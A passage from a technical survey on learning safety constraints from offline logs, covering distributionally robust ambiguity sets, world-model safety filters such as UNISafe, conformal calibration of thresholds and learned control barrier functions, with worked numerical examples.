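Distance can also mislead if someone interrupts the runs. In the test with a movable barrier, engineers intervened when the car was 30 metres away, which was already too late for it to stop. With a radius of 0.5 metres, the Wasserstein answer would be 0.5/30 = 1.7%, although a crash was certain. Measuring distance by the feasibility value would avoid this, but the method is used to learn that value in the first place.

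The distance used above is the 1-Wasserstein distance. The 2-Wasserstein distance squares each movement before averaging, so at most (r/d)² of the probability can move a distance d, which reduces the 10% to 1%. If all different outcomes are treated as equally far apart, the Wasserstein set becomes a total-variation set.

### When a log can show that failure is impossible

Every answer in the table, except those from sets that can't add outcomes, correctly stays above zero no matter how many clean records there are. To conclude that failure is impossible, one has to know a minimum probability for anything that can happen, which the log can't provide.

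Suppose engineers know that every possible outcome of an action has a probability of at least 1%. Failure is then either impossible or happens at least 1% of the time. The first section showed that 299 trials without a failure put the failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence, so in this case the same trials rule out failure altogether at that confidence level.

The robust feasibility equation in the previous section needs this step when outcomes are random, since it otherwise rejects every state.

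| Known minimum probability | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.0001% | about 3 million |

These figures are for a single action. To rule out failure for 100 actions at once, with a 5% chance of any mistake, each action would need 757 trials without a failure, assuming that any possible failure has at least a 1% chance of occurring in each trial.

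A minimum probability may be available when someone designed the machine's randomness, as in a simulator that draws one of 50 faults with equal probability. Physical failures seldom have such a minimum. If engineers assume a minimum of 1% and the true failure rate is 0.1%, the action passes the test 74% of the time. A robot that then takes the action 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one failure.

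### Errors in the log and changes after it

So far, the set has covered estimation error, which is the difference between the logged frequencies and the true probabilities when the log was recorded. A set can also cover changes after the log ends, such as worn brakes or a colder winter. More records reduce estimation error but not the uncertainty about these later changes.

A radius chosen for one purpose can be too small for the other. Suppose winter could add up to five percentage points to an action's failure rate. A total-variation set of five points around 20 clean records would leave out failure rates between 5% and 13.9%, which are still consistent with the log even for summer. The likelihood set after 2,000 clean records allows failure rates only up to 0.15%, which is too low to cover the possible increase in winter. Adding the five points for winter to the likelihood set's upper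 limit gives 18.9% after 20 records and 5.1% after 2,000, and no number of summer records can bring the total below 5%.

Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made this separation into a general method. It has three steps:

1. Find the model that best fits the log, and keep every model whose predictions are close to it on average over the logged states and actions.
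2. Around each of these models, add every model that the environment could change into after deployment.
3. Choose the policy with the best worst-case value over all of them.

They also prove a limit on how far the chosen policy's worst-case value can fall below that of the best robust policy, the one they would choose if they knew the true model at the time of the log. Apart from logarithmic factors, the limit is proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of logged runs and C measures coverage. For each model that the environment could change into, they divide how often the best robust policy would visit each state and action by how often each appears in the log, then average the square of this ratio over the log. C is the largest of these averages.

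This "robust partial coverage" is weaker than requiring the log to represent every policy but stronger than ordinary single-policy coverage, because the log must also cover the places where the best robust policy would end up after a change. If the allowed changes include ice that sends the car into a ditch, and no logged run went into a ditch, C is infinite.

The requirement is especially strong for total variation, because a set with any positive radius lets the environment send the system to any state. C can then be finite only if the log includes the best robust policy's action in every state at every step after the first. A KL set needs less coverage because it can only reweight next states that were already possible, but it can't represent a new hazard such as the ditch.

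The limit for KL sets also has a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Blanchet and colleagues note that for small, finite problems this factor can be replaced with a dependence on 1 divided by the smallest positive transition probability, which the last table used for a different purpose. They call this dependence problematic when there are infinitely many states, because the smallest probability may then be arbitrarily close to zero.

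### DRO as a remedy for partial coverage

Later in 2023, in *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL*, Panaganti, Xu and colleagues used a set of models only to account for estimation error. They give each state-action pair a radius that shrinks as the number of records grows. An action with no records gets the largest radius, so the set allows almost any outcome, while the outcome probabilities for an action with thousands of records stay close to the logged frequencies. Pessimism therefore fades gradually, whereas in methods that use only logged actions, a single record removes all of it.

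They analyse four types of set, including KL(P‖P̂). To stop the KL set from excluding unseen outcomes, they add one imaginary record of each possible next state before computing the frequencies. In the two-outcome example, the log contains no failures, so the assumption that failure is possible comes from the imaginary records. Adding them raises the failure frequency from 0 to 1/22, or 4.5%. With the radius of ln(20)/20 used above, the worst case then rises from 0% to 19.7%.

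The guarantee requires single-policy coverage, so the log must contain everything the best policy does, at a rate no lower than 1/C times the policy's own. The chosen policy then comes within ε of the best one once the number of records exceeds roughly

C × |S|² / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴),

apart from constants, where |S| is the number of states and γ the discount factor. For 16 states, C = 2, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is about 500 million.

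Far fewer records were enough in an experiment by Panaganti and colleagues, who tested total-variation sets on FrozenLake, a simulated 16-state lake where the agent can slip in unintended directions and fall into holes. In one log, half of the actions came from the best policy and the other half were random. Their method found the best policy with about 4,000 records, while a method that treated the logged frequencies as the true probabilities still hadn't found it with 100,000. With equal numbers of records for every state and action, both methods succeeded, but theirs needed more data. The first log was favourable because it included the best policy's actions by design, and logs from careful operators may not include them.

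What happens if coverage fails? The proof splits the chosen policy's shortfall into two parts:

(best policy's true value − chosen policy's worst-case value) + (chosen policy's worst-case value − its true value).

The second part can't be positive if the set contains the true model, because the worst case over the set is then no better than the truth. This requires no coverage, since only the limit on the first part uses C. If the log lacks the best policy's actions, the guarantee no longer limits how much worse the chosen policy is than the best one, but the chosen policy's worst-case value is still a lower bound on its true value. The same holds for Blanchet and colleagues' method, provided the later change is one it allows for.

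Poor coverage therefore leads to caution if the set contains the true model, but can lead to optimism if the set leaves that model out, as in the corridor.

Later work on robust MDPs has mostly avoided the coverage question. Ganguly and Ghosh's 2025 guarantee for constraints assumes a simulator that can start anywhere. Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues' *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) starts from a model already learned from limited data and assumes that its error is at most ρ in total variation for every state and action. Their planner simulates possible futures from the present state. At each step it moves a share ρ of the probability from the best simulated outcomes to an unrecoverable failure state, even if no simulation ended there. They report far fewer catastrophic failures than with the ordinary planner in two test environments where the learned model was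 wrong.

The assumption about ρ makes gaps in the log easy to miss. If even one action has no records, only ρ = 100% is certain to cover it, and a planner that uses a single ρ for everything would then treat all actions as certain to fail. The guarantee also requires too much computation to use. With γ = 0.9, ρ = 0.1, four actions and an allowed error of 0.3, it requires 1.7 billion simulated outcomes for each action at every point of a tree 22 steps deep. Any practical version has to use fewer, and so loses the guarantee.

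The set that Ni and colleagues matched to methods using only logged actions fits the same pattern. It is cautious about actions missing from the logs but optimistic about outcomes missing from them.

### Choosing the radius

If the set contains the true distribution with 95% probability, the worst case in the set is a valid bound for every decision at once, including the one that looks best. This addresses the optimizer's curse, but only if the 95% applies to everything the method compares. In the earlier example with ten actions and 20 records of each, every action needs its own 99.5% set, which raises the bound for a clean record from 13.9% to 23.3%.

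*Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) and Love and Bayraksan both give the usual formula for the radius, a large-sample approximation that is poor when failures are rare. For a likelihood set, the radius is the 95% point of a chi-square distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by 2n, where m is the number of possible outcomes. With two outcomes and 20 clean records, the worst case in the set is a 9.2% failure rate. An action with that failure rate would produce a clean log 15% of the time rather than the intended 5%, so the set is too small.

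With more outcomes, the same formula can make the set far too large:

| Possible outcomes | Worst-case failure probability after 20 clean records |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.2% |
| 3 | 13.9% |
| 10 | 34.5% |
| 100 | 95.4% |

The evidence about failure is the same in every row. The set grows because it also has to cover errors in the probabilities of all the safe outcomes, which don't matter for this question. If only immediate failure matters, one can merge the outcomes into "safe" and "failed" and use the exact bound. Kuhn and colleagues report a similar large-sample result by the statistician Henry Lam, in which a radius with one degree of freedom is enough to bound a single expected loss, however many outcomes there are. This shortcut is harder to use over several steps, because one must first use the same log to decide which next states count as safe.

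For Wasserstein sets, the number of dimensions matters more. Kuhn and colleagues explain that with more than two dimensions, halving the radius of a set while still reliably containing the true distribution takes 2^d times as much data, where d is the number of dimensions. With ten dimensions, that is 1,024 times as much. The sepsis records in an earlier section had 44 measurements per period, so halving the radius would take about 18 trillion times as much data. In some prediction problems, researchers avoid this by reducing the outcome to one relevant number.

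A mathematical mistake can also make a set too small. Panaganti and colleagues found that a competing paper had applied an inequality for a single average to a whole distribution, which made its error bound look better by a factor of √|S|, or four when there are 16 states.

The allowance for later change can't be calculated from the log. It has to come from other evidence, such as logs from other winters or tests with worn brakes. If nobody can estimate it, an engineer can still report how much conditions could change without changing the decision. After 200 clean records, the failure rate is at most 1.5%, and in the earlier example continuing is the better choice up to a failure rate of 9.1%. The decision therefore holds as long as later change raises the failure rate by no more than 7.6 percentage points.

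Too large a radius increases the data needed to show that an action is safe and, with a fixed log, may rule out almost every useful path. An action needs 198 clean records to bring its worst-case failure probability down to 1% under Walley's model, 299 under the likelihood set and 18,445 under the total-variation set. Over a path of ten states with 20 clean records each, the guaranteed chance of survival is 22% under the likelihood set and less than 3% under the total-variation set.

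If the set is too large, good evidence can stop affecting the choice. Kuhn and colleagues describe an extreme case from finance, in which the best worst-case portfolio approaches an equal split between all assets as the radius grows, whatever the past returns were. Panaganti and colleagues' total-variation radius for 16 states has a similar effect when an action has few records. At 95% confidence, the set contains every possible distribution until the action has more than 16 records. An action with 15 clean records therefore has the same worst case as one with 15 crashes in 15 records, and the calculation gives the robot no reason to prefer the first.

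## Can a learned model recognise where its data ends?

The methods in the previous section determine the size of an ambiguity set by counting how often each state and action occurs in the log. Counting doesn't work for a robot with a camera, because it almost never records the same image twice. Some recent systems instead train a model on the log, estimate how far each situation lies from the data, and treat unfamiliar situations as dangerous. This helps much more when the log lacks states or actions than when it lacks an outcome.

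### How an imagined crash disappears

A world model is a learned simulator. An encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called the latent, and a second network predicts the next latent from the current one and an action. A third network, trained on failure labels in the log, classifies each latent as a failure or not. A method can then simulate many actions in the model and apply the feasibility update from earlier sections to the results. A safety filter can use the resulting values for its checks.

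Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car that had to avoid a circle and a rectangle. No run in the log had entered the rectangle. When they used the world model to simulate a path into it, the imagined car vanished from the rectangle and reappeared in a safe place.

Suppose h is −0.3, −0.1 and then +0.2 as the real car drives into the rectangle. If the model instead predicts a safe last state where h is −0.5, the worst value on the path is −0.1, and the path looks safe. Searching for the best action makes this error more likely to matter, because a falsely predicted jump out of danger can look better than any real escape.

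Researchers call such errors hallucinations, which *MEND* (2026) defines as predictions that the true dynamics do not allow. A predicted state can look ordinary and still be a hallucination if the car could not have reached it.

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) studies a model trained on video from 200 simulated tasks. Given an unfamiliar maze, the model could place the player and the goal correctly but draw the walls of another maze from its training data. In the game Pong, a ball that had left the field could jump back into play. Sometimes the prediction hardly depended on the action. Hansen and Wang found that these errors were concentrated where data were sparse.

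They also reduced errors in ten unfamiliar tasks by collecting 50 new runs of each, which is impossible with a fixed log. Sampling the existing data more evenly across tasks improved predictions too, but it adds no new records.

### Turning disagreement into a boundary

Seo and colleagues' method, UNISafe, tries to detect the step at which the simulation leaves the data:

1. It trains five or ten networks, with different random starting weights, to predict the next latent from logged transitions. Each gives a normal distribution with its own mean and variance.
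2. For any latent and action, it measures how much the networks disagree.
3. It sets a threshold ε using held-out runs from the log.
4. It treats every transition with a disagreement D above ε as a failure, by replacing h with max{h, κ(D − ε)}, where κ is a positive constant.
5. It computes the feasibility value from imagined paths of up to 20 or 30 steps.
6. During operation, it overrides a proposed action if the disagreement is above ε or if the predicted next state has too high a feasibility value.

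A state therefore counts as unsafe if every path from it leads to a known failure or an unfamiliar transition. Methods restricted to logged actions make a similar worst-case assumption, but here the threshold determines what counts as logged.

Disagreement has to be separated from ordinary randomness. If a coin flip decides where a block lands, all the networks may correctly predict a wide spread, and more data would not narrow it. UNISafe therefore takes the entropy (a measure of spread) of the networks' combined prediction and subtracts the average entropy of their separate predictions. With two networks and a single number to predict, this gives

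D = ln[2 / (1 + e^(−d²/4σ²))],

where d is the distance between their mean predictions and σ is the standard deviation that both assign. Suppose the means are one metre apart. If σ is half a metre, D is 0.38, but if σ is five metres, D is only 0.005, because the two predictions almost coincide.

The threshold, ε, comes from conformal prediction, a method for choosing a cut-off with a known error rate without assuming any particular distribution. In the car experiments, Seo and colleagues held back 500 runs from training. They scored each run by the disagreement level that 95% of its steps stay at or below, and set ε to the 476th smallest score. If a new run comes from the same process as these 500, its score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is no higher than ε is 476/501, or about 95%.

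Then, in at least 95% of new runs like those in the log, at most 5% of steps will exceed the threshold. This limits false alarms, but not the number of unfamiliar transitions that go undetected. Estimating that number requires examples of unfamiliar transitions, which the log by definition lacks. The next section covers what calibration can achieve when the log does contain failures.

False alarms can also accumulate along a path. If each ordinary step has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, 26% of 30-step paths will contain at least one false alarm. UNISafe can often choose another path, but when few are available, it may reject a safe state.

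### Cars that had never crashed

In one test, a simulated car failed if it strayed more than 0.6 metres from the centre line. The log contained 1,000 safe runs and no failures, so the filter had to infer the danger zone entirely from unfamiliarity. Seo and colleagues knew the true dynamics, so they could compute the exact safe set for comparison. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the share of safe states that a method labels correctly and the share of unsafe states that it labels correctly.

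| Way of detecting unfamiliarity | Unsafe states judged safe | Safe states judged unsafe | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNISafe | 4.9% | 6.9% | 0.94 |
| UNISafe, threshold raised by 0.3 | 56.1% | 1.3% | 0.71 |
| UNISafe, threshold lowered by 0.3 | 3.3% | 14.8% | 0.91 |
| Rarity of the latent alone | 43.8% | 0.7% | 0.78 |

Raising the threshold did far more harm than lowering it. The last row shows why UNISafe checks the transition rather than the state it leads to. A hallucinated state resembles the training data, so a check for unusual states tends to accept it.

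Another test resembles the case of careful operators. The log held 1,000 runs by an expert that avoided an obstacle and every state from which a collision was inevitable. Seo and colleagues then added different numbers of random runs, some of which crashed. Without random runs, a filter based only on known failures had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, no better than guessing, while UNISafe reached 0.84. With 50 random runs, the filter reached 0.84 and UNISafe 0.93. With 500, both reached 0.97, so the disagreement check no longer improved accuracy.

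Better judgments also led to safer driving in difficult cases. Seo and colleagues started the car from 181 states that were still safe but pointed it towards the obstacle. When the log contained 50 random runs, UNISafe kept the car safe in 82% of these tests, compared with 63% for the filter based on known failures.

### Pulling a block from a stack

In the next, harder task, a simulated robot arm had to pull out the middle of three stacked blocks so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. The log had 3,000 runs, both safe and unsafe, and Seo and colleagues tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

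| Filter | Success | Failure | Timeout | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| CQL | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| COMBO | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |

"Total uncertainty" is a simpler measure that doesn't separate disagreement from randomness. Its failure rate was slightly lower (18% versus 20%), but with 1,000 runs that difference could easily be chance. The difference in timeouts is much too large to be chance. A robot that flags every unpredictable contact between blocks will avoid many actions that the log covers well.

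CQL is the conservative Q-learning mentioned earlier, and COMBO extends CQL's penalty on unlogged actions to transitions simulated by a learned model. Neither method measures how unfamiliar an action is, and both did worse than the filter based on known failures. COMBO overrode more than half of all steps without reducing the failure rate.

Seo and colleagues attribute this to the penalty distorting the values, so that zero no longer separates safe states from unsafe ones. In ordinary reward learning, a penalty can work as long as it ranks good actions above bad ones. A safety filter also needs the sign to be right. If a penalty raises the danger estimate of a safe action from −1 to +0.5, the filter will reject the action even if it still ranks first. Seo and colleagues used calibration data to choose a new cut-off for these methods, but this did not fix the problem.

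Using disagreement as a soft penalty also worked badly. When Seo and colleagues trained a controller offline and subtracted half the disagreement from its reward, it failed in 63% of runs. Adding UNISafe as a filter reduced this to 26%, although 33% of runs then timed out. Under a soft penalty, a controller can still take an unfamiliar step if the predicted reward is large enough, and a model that is hallucinating may predict a reward that large.

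A filter without the disagreement check can be worse than no filter. With a different controller, trained by imitation, the filter based on known failures raised the failure rate from 44% to 51%. UNISafe lowered it to 15%, again with 28% timeouts.

Seo and colleagues also tested a real robot arm on the game Jenga, in which players pull blocks from a tower. They replayed 50 sequences of commands that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the other filter.

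### When the predictors agree and are wrong

UNISafe relies on its networks disagreeing where the world model is inaccurate. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on four simulated movement tasks, using the same general type of world model. They started from familiar and unfamiliar states, had the model predict 50 steps ahead, then ran the same actions in the true simulator.

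The five networks disagreed strongly at first when predicting from unfamiliar states. Their disagreement soon fell to the level seen from familiar states, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The imagined paths seemed to drift back to parts of the latent space with plenty of data, whatever the real body was doing. The model also consistently predicted more reward than the actions earned.

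UNISafe has some protection against this. Its feasibility value depends on the worst moment along a path, so a single step with disagreement above the threshold is enough to trigger the protection, even if disagreement falls afterwards. But an error that builds up over many steps would not trigger it if disagreement stayed below the threshold at every step. Berger and colleagues did not test a safety filter, and they describe their evidence for the drift as qualitative.

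Hansen and Wang's results look more encouraging. They tested three warning signals, including how much a predicted latent changes when the model decodes it into an image and encodes it again. Each signal had an absolute correlation of about 0.80 with the prediction error over 24-frame sequences. The two findings are compatible because Hansen and Wang compared many sequences from 200 tasks, and a signal can identify the badly predicted ones without tracking how the error grows within one long simulation. They also used a different type of world model and measured these correlations only on tasks in its training data.

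Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, found a clearer failure. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery patch that made the car move 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's disagreement stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. They also mapped the disagreement across positions and directions and saw no noticeable difference between the patch and the rest of the road.

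Like PROCO's ensemble, these networks all learned from the same log, so they had the same gaps. The car always moved at its normal speed in that log, so every network predicted that speed. In the first section's terms, the log contained the states and actions but not the outcome.

Another filter, ACoFi, also failed to react. It adjusts its caution by comparing its safety value with the value implied one step later. But both values come from the same world model, so they can agree and still be wrong about the road.

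### Measuring the error during operation

Cao and Bansal's remedy compares the world model's predictions with what the sensors then record. At each step, their filter does the following:

1. It encodes the new camera image and measures the distance between this latent and the one the model predicted.
2. It chooses a radius large enough to cover most of the errors recorded so far.
3. It predicts the latent that the proposed action would lead to, and searches within that radius for the state with the worst feasibility value.
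4. It overrides the action if this worst value is too high.

This is maxmin reasoning with an ambiguity set that grows when predictions turn out badly and shrinks when they improve. Adaptive conformal inference, a version of conformal prediction for changing conditions, sets the radius. Cao and Bansal aim for 20% of prediction errors to exceed the radius. When an error exceeds it, the method lowers by four percentage points the miss rate it uses to choose the next radius. Otherwise, it raises that rate by one point, so the adjustments balance when one error in five exceeds the radius.

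A cap on the radius, set from held-out runs, prevents the search from including latents that don't correspond to anything physical. The filter starts with the radius at this cap because it has no recorded errors yet.

Cao and Bansal prove a loose limit on how often the error exceeds the radius. With their simulation settings, the limit allows this at up to 47% of the steps in a 100-step run, or nearly 30% in a very long one. It holds with 95% probability only if new runs resemble the held-out ones. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method does not formally guarantee safety.

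On the slippery patch, the prediction error rose as soon as the car sped up, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time. The remedy uses information that no log contains, because the error on the current road can be measured only while the car is driving on it. It therefore improves safety during operation but does not make the judgment drawn from the log more reliable.

The prediction error may also come too late. The braking car from the first section needs 38.6 metres to stop from 100 km/h on a dry road, and 77.2 metres if ice halves its braking power. If it first brakes 50 metres from the wall, the prediction error will reveal the ice, but the state will already be doomed. To avoid the crash, the car would have to test its brakes earlier or slow down before detecting the ice.

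Cao and Bansal also simulated a robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under normal conditions, their method had the fewest failures and about as many successes as the others. They then delayed the model's camera images or changed the length of its time steps. UNISafe had the fewest failures under these disturbances, but it often stalled. Its disagreement, which had been too low on the slippery patch, repeatedly crossed the threshold, and the arm could not recover. Cao and Bansal's method had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the filter based on known failures.

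In their hardware test, a robot arm threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 successful and 20 failed sequences with each of four filters in each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs.

| Condition | Result for sequences that had failed |
|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | All four filters rescued many |
| Sudden, forceful throw | Cao and Bansal's filter and UNISafe still rescued many; the other two rescued few |
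| Camera images delayed by ten steps | Cao and Bansal's filter rescued about twice as many as the next best |

UNISafe detected the forceful throw because the action was unfamiliar. In a delayed-image run that Cao and Bansal examined closely, UNISafe's disagreement stayed below the threshold even though the model's predictions were wrong. They suggest this is because old images still look familiar. The exact ratios are uncertain because each condition had only 20 failed sequences. The commands were also replays, so UNISafe could not stall as it had in the simulation.

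### Which imagined outcomes are plausible?

A fixed radius in latent space is a crude guide to what could happen, because two latents can be close together even when no physical event leads from one to the other. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) therefore build the set from the world model's predicted distribution and exclude next states that are too unfamiliar. They then choose the action with the best worst case in the set.

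Their example is a car whose steering command sometimes reverses at random. Turning right next to an obstacle is dangerous because the car might turn left, while driving straight is safe because a reversal changes nothing. A filter that uses only the expected outcome can miss this danger. On a real robot arm, their approach reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

Seo and Bajcsy remove unfamiliar next states from the worst case as implausible, whereas UNISafe treats an unfamiliar transition as a failure. Their approach suits disturbances that appear in the log at least occasionally, such as the reversed steering. If no logged run had ended in a ditch, the approach would probably exclude the ditch from the worst case too.

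### Barrier functions that avoid unfamiliar states

Some filters learn a control barrier function instead of simulating long paths. This function gives each state a score b that is positive in every failed state. From any state with a score of zero or below, some action must keep the score's rate of increase to at most −γb, where γ is a positive constant (not the discount factor). With γ = 0.5, a score of −4 may rise by up to 2 per second and a score of −1 by up to 0.5. At zero, the score may not rise at all. Under standard smoothness conditions, the system can therefore stay at or below zero forever, so every state with such a score is feasible.

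The filter usually selects the allowed action closest to the proposed one. But if a neural network learns b from a log, nothing ensures that the condition holds between or beyond the recorded states.

Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, add a training term, based on conservative Q-learning (CQL), that makes unfamiliar states look less safe. For each safe logged state, they sample random actions, predict where each would lead, and raise the barrier value b (higher means less safe) in the predicted states. They tested the barrier as a filter on two controllers trained by imitation, in a navigation task with camera images. On average, the controllers collided in 29% of runs and reached the goal in 95% without a filter. With an ordinary learned barrier, these rates were 11% and 73%, and with the conservative one they were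 0% and 90%. No collisions in 100 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 3%.

A CQL-like term helped here, although CQL itself did badly with the blocks. One likely reason is that Tabbara and Sibai had labels for safe and unsafe states and used them to set the scores of recorded states. Their added term was designed to change only the scores of imagined states. Their tasks were also simpler, and nobody has compared the two methods on the same task.

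Tabbara and Sibai also tested a barrier that learns only from safe runs and treats states reached by unlikely actions as unsafe. In a simulated swimming task, it raised the average safety cost from 1.49 to 5.1 times the limit, while their own barrier lowered it to 0.59. In two-dimensional navigation, the agent rarely reached its goal with this barrier. They explain that the runs lay close together, so an action that was unusual in one run often led to a state that another run had visited safely, and that state was then labelled both safe and unsafe.

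In *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025) initially leave states shortly before a collision unlabelled. The collision may or may not have been avoidable from these states. Later in training, they label such a state safe only if some action leads to a next state that the barrier scores as safe and that resembles the training data. This is like one round of the removal procedure from the first section, with an added test for familiarity.

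The barrier was trained on 40 minutes of a person driving a robot around pedestrians. In 30 test runs, the robot succeeded 28 times, compared with 14 for a standard learned barrier and 26 for the best conventional navigation program. In both failures, pedestrians moved in ways that were not in the log. As on the slippery patch, something unfamiliar could happen even when the robot was in a familiar position.

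### When is unfamiliarity a good sign of danger?

The answer depends on why a manoeuvre is missing from the log. Suppose 50 of 1,000 possible manoeuvres are dangerous and operators have avoided all of them. If the operators have tried 99% of the safe ones, about 60 manoeuvres are unfamiliar and 84% of those are dangerous. If they have tried only 20% of the safe ones, 810 are unfamiliar and only 6% of those are dangerous. A filter that rejects every unfamiliar manoeuvre is useful in the first case, but in the second it blocks mostly safe ones.

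UNISafe's test with expert runs resembled the first case. The expert acted at random wherever that was safe and took care only near states where failure was unavoidable, so the states missing from the log were largely the dangerous ones. Human drivers leave much larger gaps in their logs, because they follow habits and keep a wide margin from danger.

Even in that test, Seo and colleagues had to supply extra knowledge. A car that avoided the obstacle could leave the mapped area and enter a region that was safe but unfamiliar. To avoid penalising this, they used the car's true position to switch off the disagreement penalty there. A robot with only the log and a camera would not have this information.

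The safest action may also be uncommon in the logs. The filter, like a method restricted to logged actions, may reject emergency braking if drivers rarely brake hard. Engineers can reduce this problem by recording emergency manoeuvres in a safe place before training.

Unfamiliarity also can't reveal a danger that the latent does not represent. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can share one latent, and the filter must then accept both or reject both. This would happen if, for example, dry and icy roads looked the same on camera.

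When even the fallback action is unfamiliar, Seo and colleagues suggest that the robot halt and ask for help. In the Jenga task, the robot did not halt when the target block changed colour, because the world model still predicted reliably, but it did halt when the image changed much more. Halting is a practical way to give a "cannot tell" verdict, if stopping is itself safe.

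## What does calibration on held-out logs guarantee?

UNISafe sets its threshold using ordinary runs, so it can limit false alarms but not missed dangers. If a log contains failures, engineers can hold some of them out of training and use them to limit missed dangers instead. This guarantee holds even for a bad filter, but only for failures that resemble the recorded ones, and deploying the filter can invalidate the guarantee.

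### Choosing a threshold from recorded failures

Suppose a filter scores the danger of every proposed action from 0 to 1 and refuses any action that scores at or above a threshold. Engineers want it to accept at most 5% of the actions that lead to failure. They score 19 recorded failures kept out of training, and the lowest three scores are 0.31, 0.42 and 0.47. They set the threshold to 0.31.

The filter then accepts a new failure only if it scores below all 19. If the new failure comes from the same process as the others, the probability of that is 1 in 20, by the ranking argument behind UNISafe's threshold. In general, with n held-out failures and a permitted miss rate of δ, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. Since k must be at least 1, n must be at least 1/δ − 1, which is 19 failures for a miss rate of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With 18 failures,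 the method can guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% only by refusing everything.

A log from careful operators may contain fewer than 19 failures. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) say in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* that a policy with no failures in a large number of runs is presumably safe enough without a warning system. But this applies only to the policy that produced the runs, not to a new policy trained on them.

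The 5% is an average over the sets of 19 failures that the engineers could have drawn. For about 14% of such sets, the filter's true miss rate is above 10%. To be 95% confident that the true miss rate is at most 5%, they would need 59 failures, again with the lowest score as the threshold.

The guarantee also doesn't limit the share of accepted actions that fail. Suppose one in ten proposed actions would lead to failure, and the filter accepts 5% of those. If it accepts 80% of the safe actions, 0.7% of accepted actions fail, but that rises to 2.7% if it accepts only 20% of the safe ones.

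Misses can also add up over a run. If a planner proposes 14 dangerous actions and the filter misses each independently with a probability of 5%, there is a 51% chance that it accepts at least one. Feldman and colleagues avoid this problem by ending each recorded run at its first unsafe state and calibrating on that state alone, so the permitted miss rate applies to whole runs. In their simulation, a quadcopter crashed into pillars in 52% of runs. With 25 recorded crashes and a permitted miss rate of 20%, at most 10.4% of runs should on average end in a crash without a warning, and none of the 50 test runs did.

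### Failures of a kind the log never recorded

A new kind of failure does not come from the same process as the recorded ones. Feldman and colleagues tested this case by setting the permitted miss rate at 5% and recording crashes only from flights that started in one half of the room. On flights from the other half, the quadcopter hit pillars that appeared in no recorded crash, and the miss rate rose as more test flights started there. When a quarter of the recorded crashes came from that half, the miss rate stayed near 5% whatever share of test flights started there.

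Suppose a share q of future failures is of a kind not recorded in the log. If the filter misses all of these and at most a share δ of the rest, its overall miss rate can be as high as q + (1 − q)δ. With q = 20% and δ = 5%, that is 24%. We cannot determine q from the log.

Better labels can add some of the missing failures. In Feldman and colleagues' method, a person watches the runs and stops any that look unsafe, and every stop counts as a failure. In the earlier test with a movable barrier, the engineers' interventions left only records that looked safe, but labelling each intervention as a failure would have provided examples to calibrate on. By the time they intervened, the car could no longer avoid a crash, so the engineers would also have had to label the state from about a third of a second earlier.

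### How many safe actions must a filter refuse?

Calibration does not limit how many safe actions a filter refuses. Even a filter with random scores can satisfy the guarantee. With a permitted miss rate of 2%, it would accept about 2% of dangerous actions and refuse about 98% of safe ones.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, November 2026) studies how a filter's conservatism depends on the latent. A latent filter's only inputs are the latent and the proposed action, so it must treat states that share a latent alike. A safe state and a dangerous one can share a latent because the sensors don't register the difference or because the encoder discards it. A second encoder can recover the difference only in the latter case.

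Latents almost never repeat exactly, so Mootz and colleagues group similar ones together. They divide the latents into 100 clusters and the actions into nine bins, which gives 900 cells. The overlap is the share of safe logged actions whose cell also contains a dangerous one. A small example has three cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 9 |

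Of the 100 safe actions, 60 are in cells B and C, so the overlap is 60%. Mootz and colleagues prove that this is the smallest share of safe actions a filter can refuse if it gives one verdict per cell and accepts no logged dangerous action. Such a filter must refuse every cell that contains a logged dangerous action, here B and C, so it also refuses the 60 safe actions in them. If it refuses no other cells, it refuses exactly 60% of the safe actions.

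They then measured the overlap in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal. The system receives camera images and the ball's position and speed. A block sits in a random place, and only the camera shows it. An action is a series of five pushes. If the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes instead. An action counts as dangerous if the ball hits a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that follows. The log contains 3,000 runs of random actions.

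Mootz and colleagues compared three designs, which use the safety labels in different ways:

- **Planner latent:** the world model trains without the labels, and a classifier learns them from its latent.
- **Joint latent:** the world model also learns to predict the labels during its own training.
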